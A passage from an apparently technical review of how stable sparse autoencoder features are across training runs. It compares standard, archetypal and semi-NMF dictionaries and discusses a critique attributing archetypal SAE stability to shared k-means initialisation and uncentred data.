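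The poor reconstruction probably arose because semi-NMF training stopped well short of the best solution. An SAE obeys the same sign constraints, so every SAE solution is also a valid semi-NMF solution. The best semi-NMF with the same number of active features must therefore reconstruct the training data at least as well as the SAE. A penalty on the coefficients adds some error by shrinking them, but the SAE with a penalty had this error too and still reached 83.9%.

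The stability of features across runs doesn't show whether they are real. NMF returns the same two features every time on the three rays in the quadrant, and always misses the third. Conversely, if a network had 10,000 features and each run found a random 2,000 of them, two runs would share only about a fifth of their features, even though every feature in both would be real.

The score is also hard to interpret. *Archetypal SAE* takes a stability of about 0.5 to mean, as a first approximation, that half the features return and the other half are new. But the two triangles in the earlier example have no features in common, and their stability is also 0.5 because every turned feature is 60° from its match.

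The last two columns of the table raise a further concern about semi-NMF. A coherence of 0.999 means that at least two of its features are almost identical. *Archetypal SAE* treats a low stable rank as a sign of useful structure, but it also means that a single direction accounts for a large share of the features' total squared length. By the usual definition, that share is 19% for semi-NMF, which has a stable rank of 5.4, compared with 0.7% for the SAE with a cap.

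Features that share a direction match better across runs, whatever else they represent. This can explain only a small part of semi-NMF's stability, because a stable rank of 5.4 limits the average similarity between randomly paired features to 0.19. Near-duplicate features could also increase semi-NMF's stability by giving each feature several good candidates for a match.

SAEs trained on language models also differ between runs. Barez and colleagues, citing work by Paulo and Belrose, report that often fewer than half of the features stay the same when only the seed changes. Frequent features with a clear meaning tend to recur across runs, while rare or context-specific ones vary. Broad groups of related features may be more consistent than the individual features in them. Runs may be finding the same common features and sampling different parts of a long list of rare ones, but the pattern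 would also fit if the rare features were mostly artefacts.

Shafran and colleagues compared starting points only by average scores, so their results don't show how closely the features that semi-NMF finds in MLP neurons agree between runs.

### Shared starting points

In June 2026, *Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung) challenged the claim that archetypal SAEs are stable. An archetypal SAE starts with its features at the centres of k-means clusters, and every run used the same centres, so the runs had identical dictionaries before training. Brzozowski and Chung distinguish stability, which is agreement between runs at the end of training, from stabilisation, in which runs that start with different dictionaries become more similar. Only stabilisation is evidence that the data determine the features.

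To test for stabilisation, they trained pairs of SAEs with 4,096 features on the residual stream of Pythia-160M and tracked the distance between the two dictionaries in each pair. This distance is one minus the cosine similarity of each feature to its nearest counterpart, averaged over features. With random starts, it fell to about 0.17 after 50 million tokens for standard SAEs, and from about 0.88 to 0.35 for archetypal SAEs. The archetypal constraint therefore slowed convergence in this experiment.

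They also initialised a standard SAE with k-means. The table shows R² as a fraction and the distance between two runs after one-to-one matching (one minus the stability score).

| Method | DINOv2, distance | DINOv2, R² | Pythia, distance | Pythia, R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SAE, random start | 0.433 | 0.573 | 0.200 | 0.937 |
| Archetypal SAE, shared k-means start | 0.243 | 0.542 | 0.170 | 0.758 |
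| Standard SAE, shared k-means start | 0.068 | 0.570 | 0.112 | 0.914 |

The standard SAE with the shared start was the most stable in both settings and reconstructed better than the archetypal SAE. On DINOv2, its distance was 0.068, which corresponds to a stability of 0.932, with no constraint on the features.

The other objection is that a large average activation inflates cosine similarity, because features near the data then all point roughly towards that average. The k-means centres had a mean pairwise similarity of 0.298 for DINOv2 and 0.362 for Pythia. Subtracting the average activation first reduced both figures to about zero. *Archetypal SAE* describes standardising the data, which would remove the average, but Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the public code.

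Removing the average also weakens the archetypal constraint. The centred data have an average of zero, so the origin lies inside the region formed by weighted averages of data points. That region therefore contains a short vector in every direction the data span. The constraint still limits a feature's length, which matters if the coefficients are penalised, but it no longer excludes any of these directions. The same is true of convex NMF on centred data.

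The evidence for the critique is narrow. The DINOv2 experiment used only photographs of rabbits, and the language experiments used one layer of one small model. Brzozowski and Chung didn't vary the settings they took from the original code, and they didn't test NMF or semi-NMF.

Their result nevertheless affects how to interpret semi-NMF's score of 0.925, because a shared start alone produced a similar score for an ordinary SAE. K-means is a common start for semi-NMF too, and two runs may agree because they begin from the same clusters. A fair comparison would start every method from different random dictionaries on centred data and record the distance between runs throughout training. Agreement between those runs would show that the data and the constraints lead to one dictionary, but that dictionary could still lack some of the network's features, as with the three rays in the quadrant.
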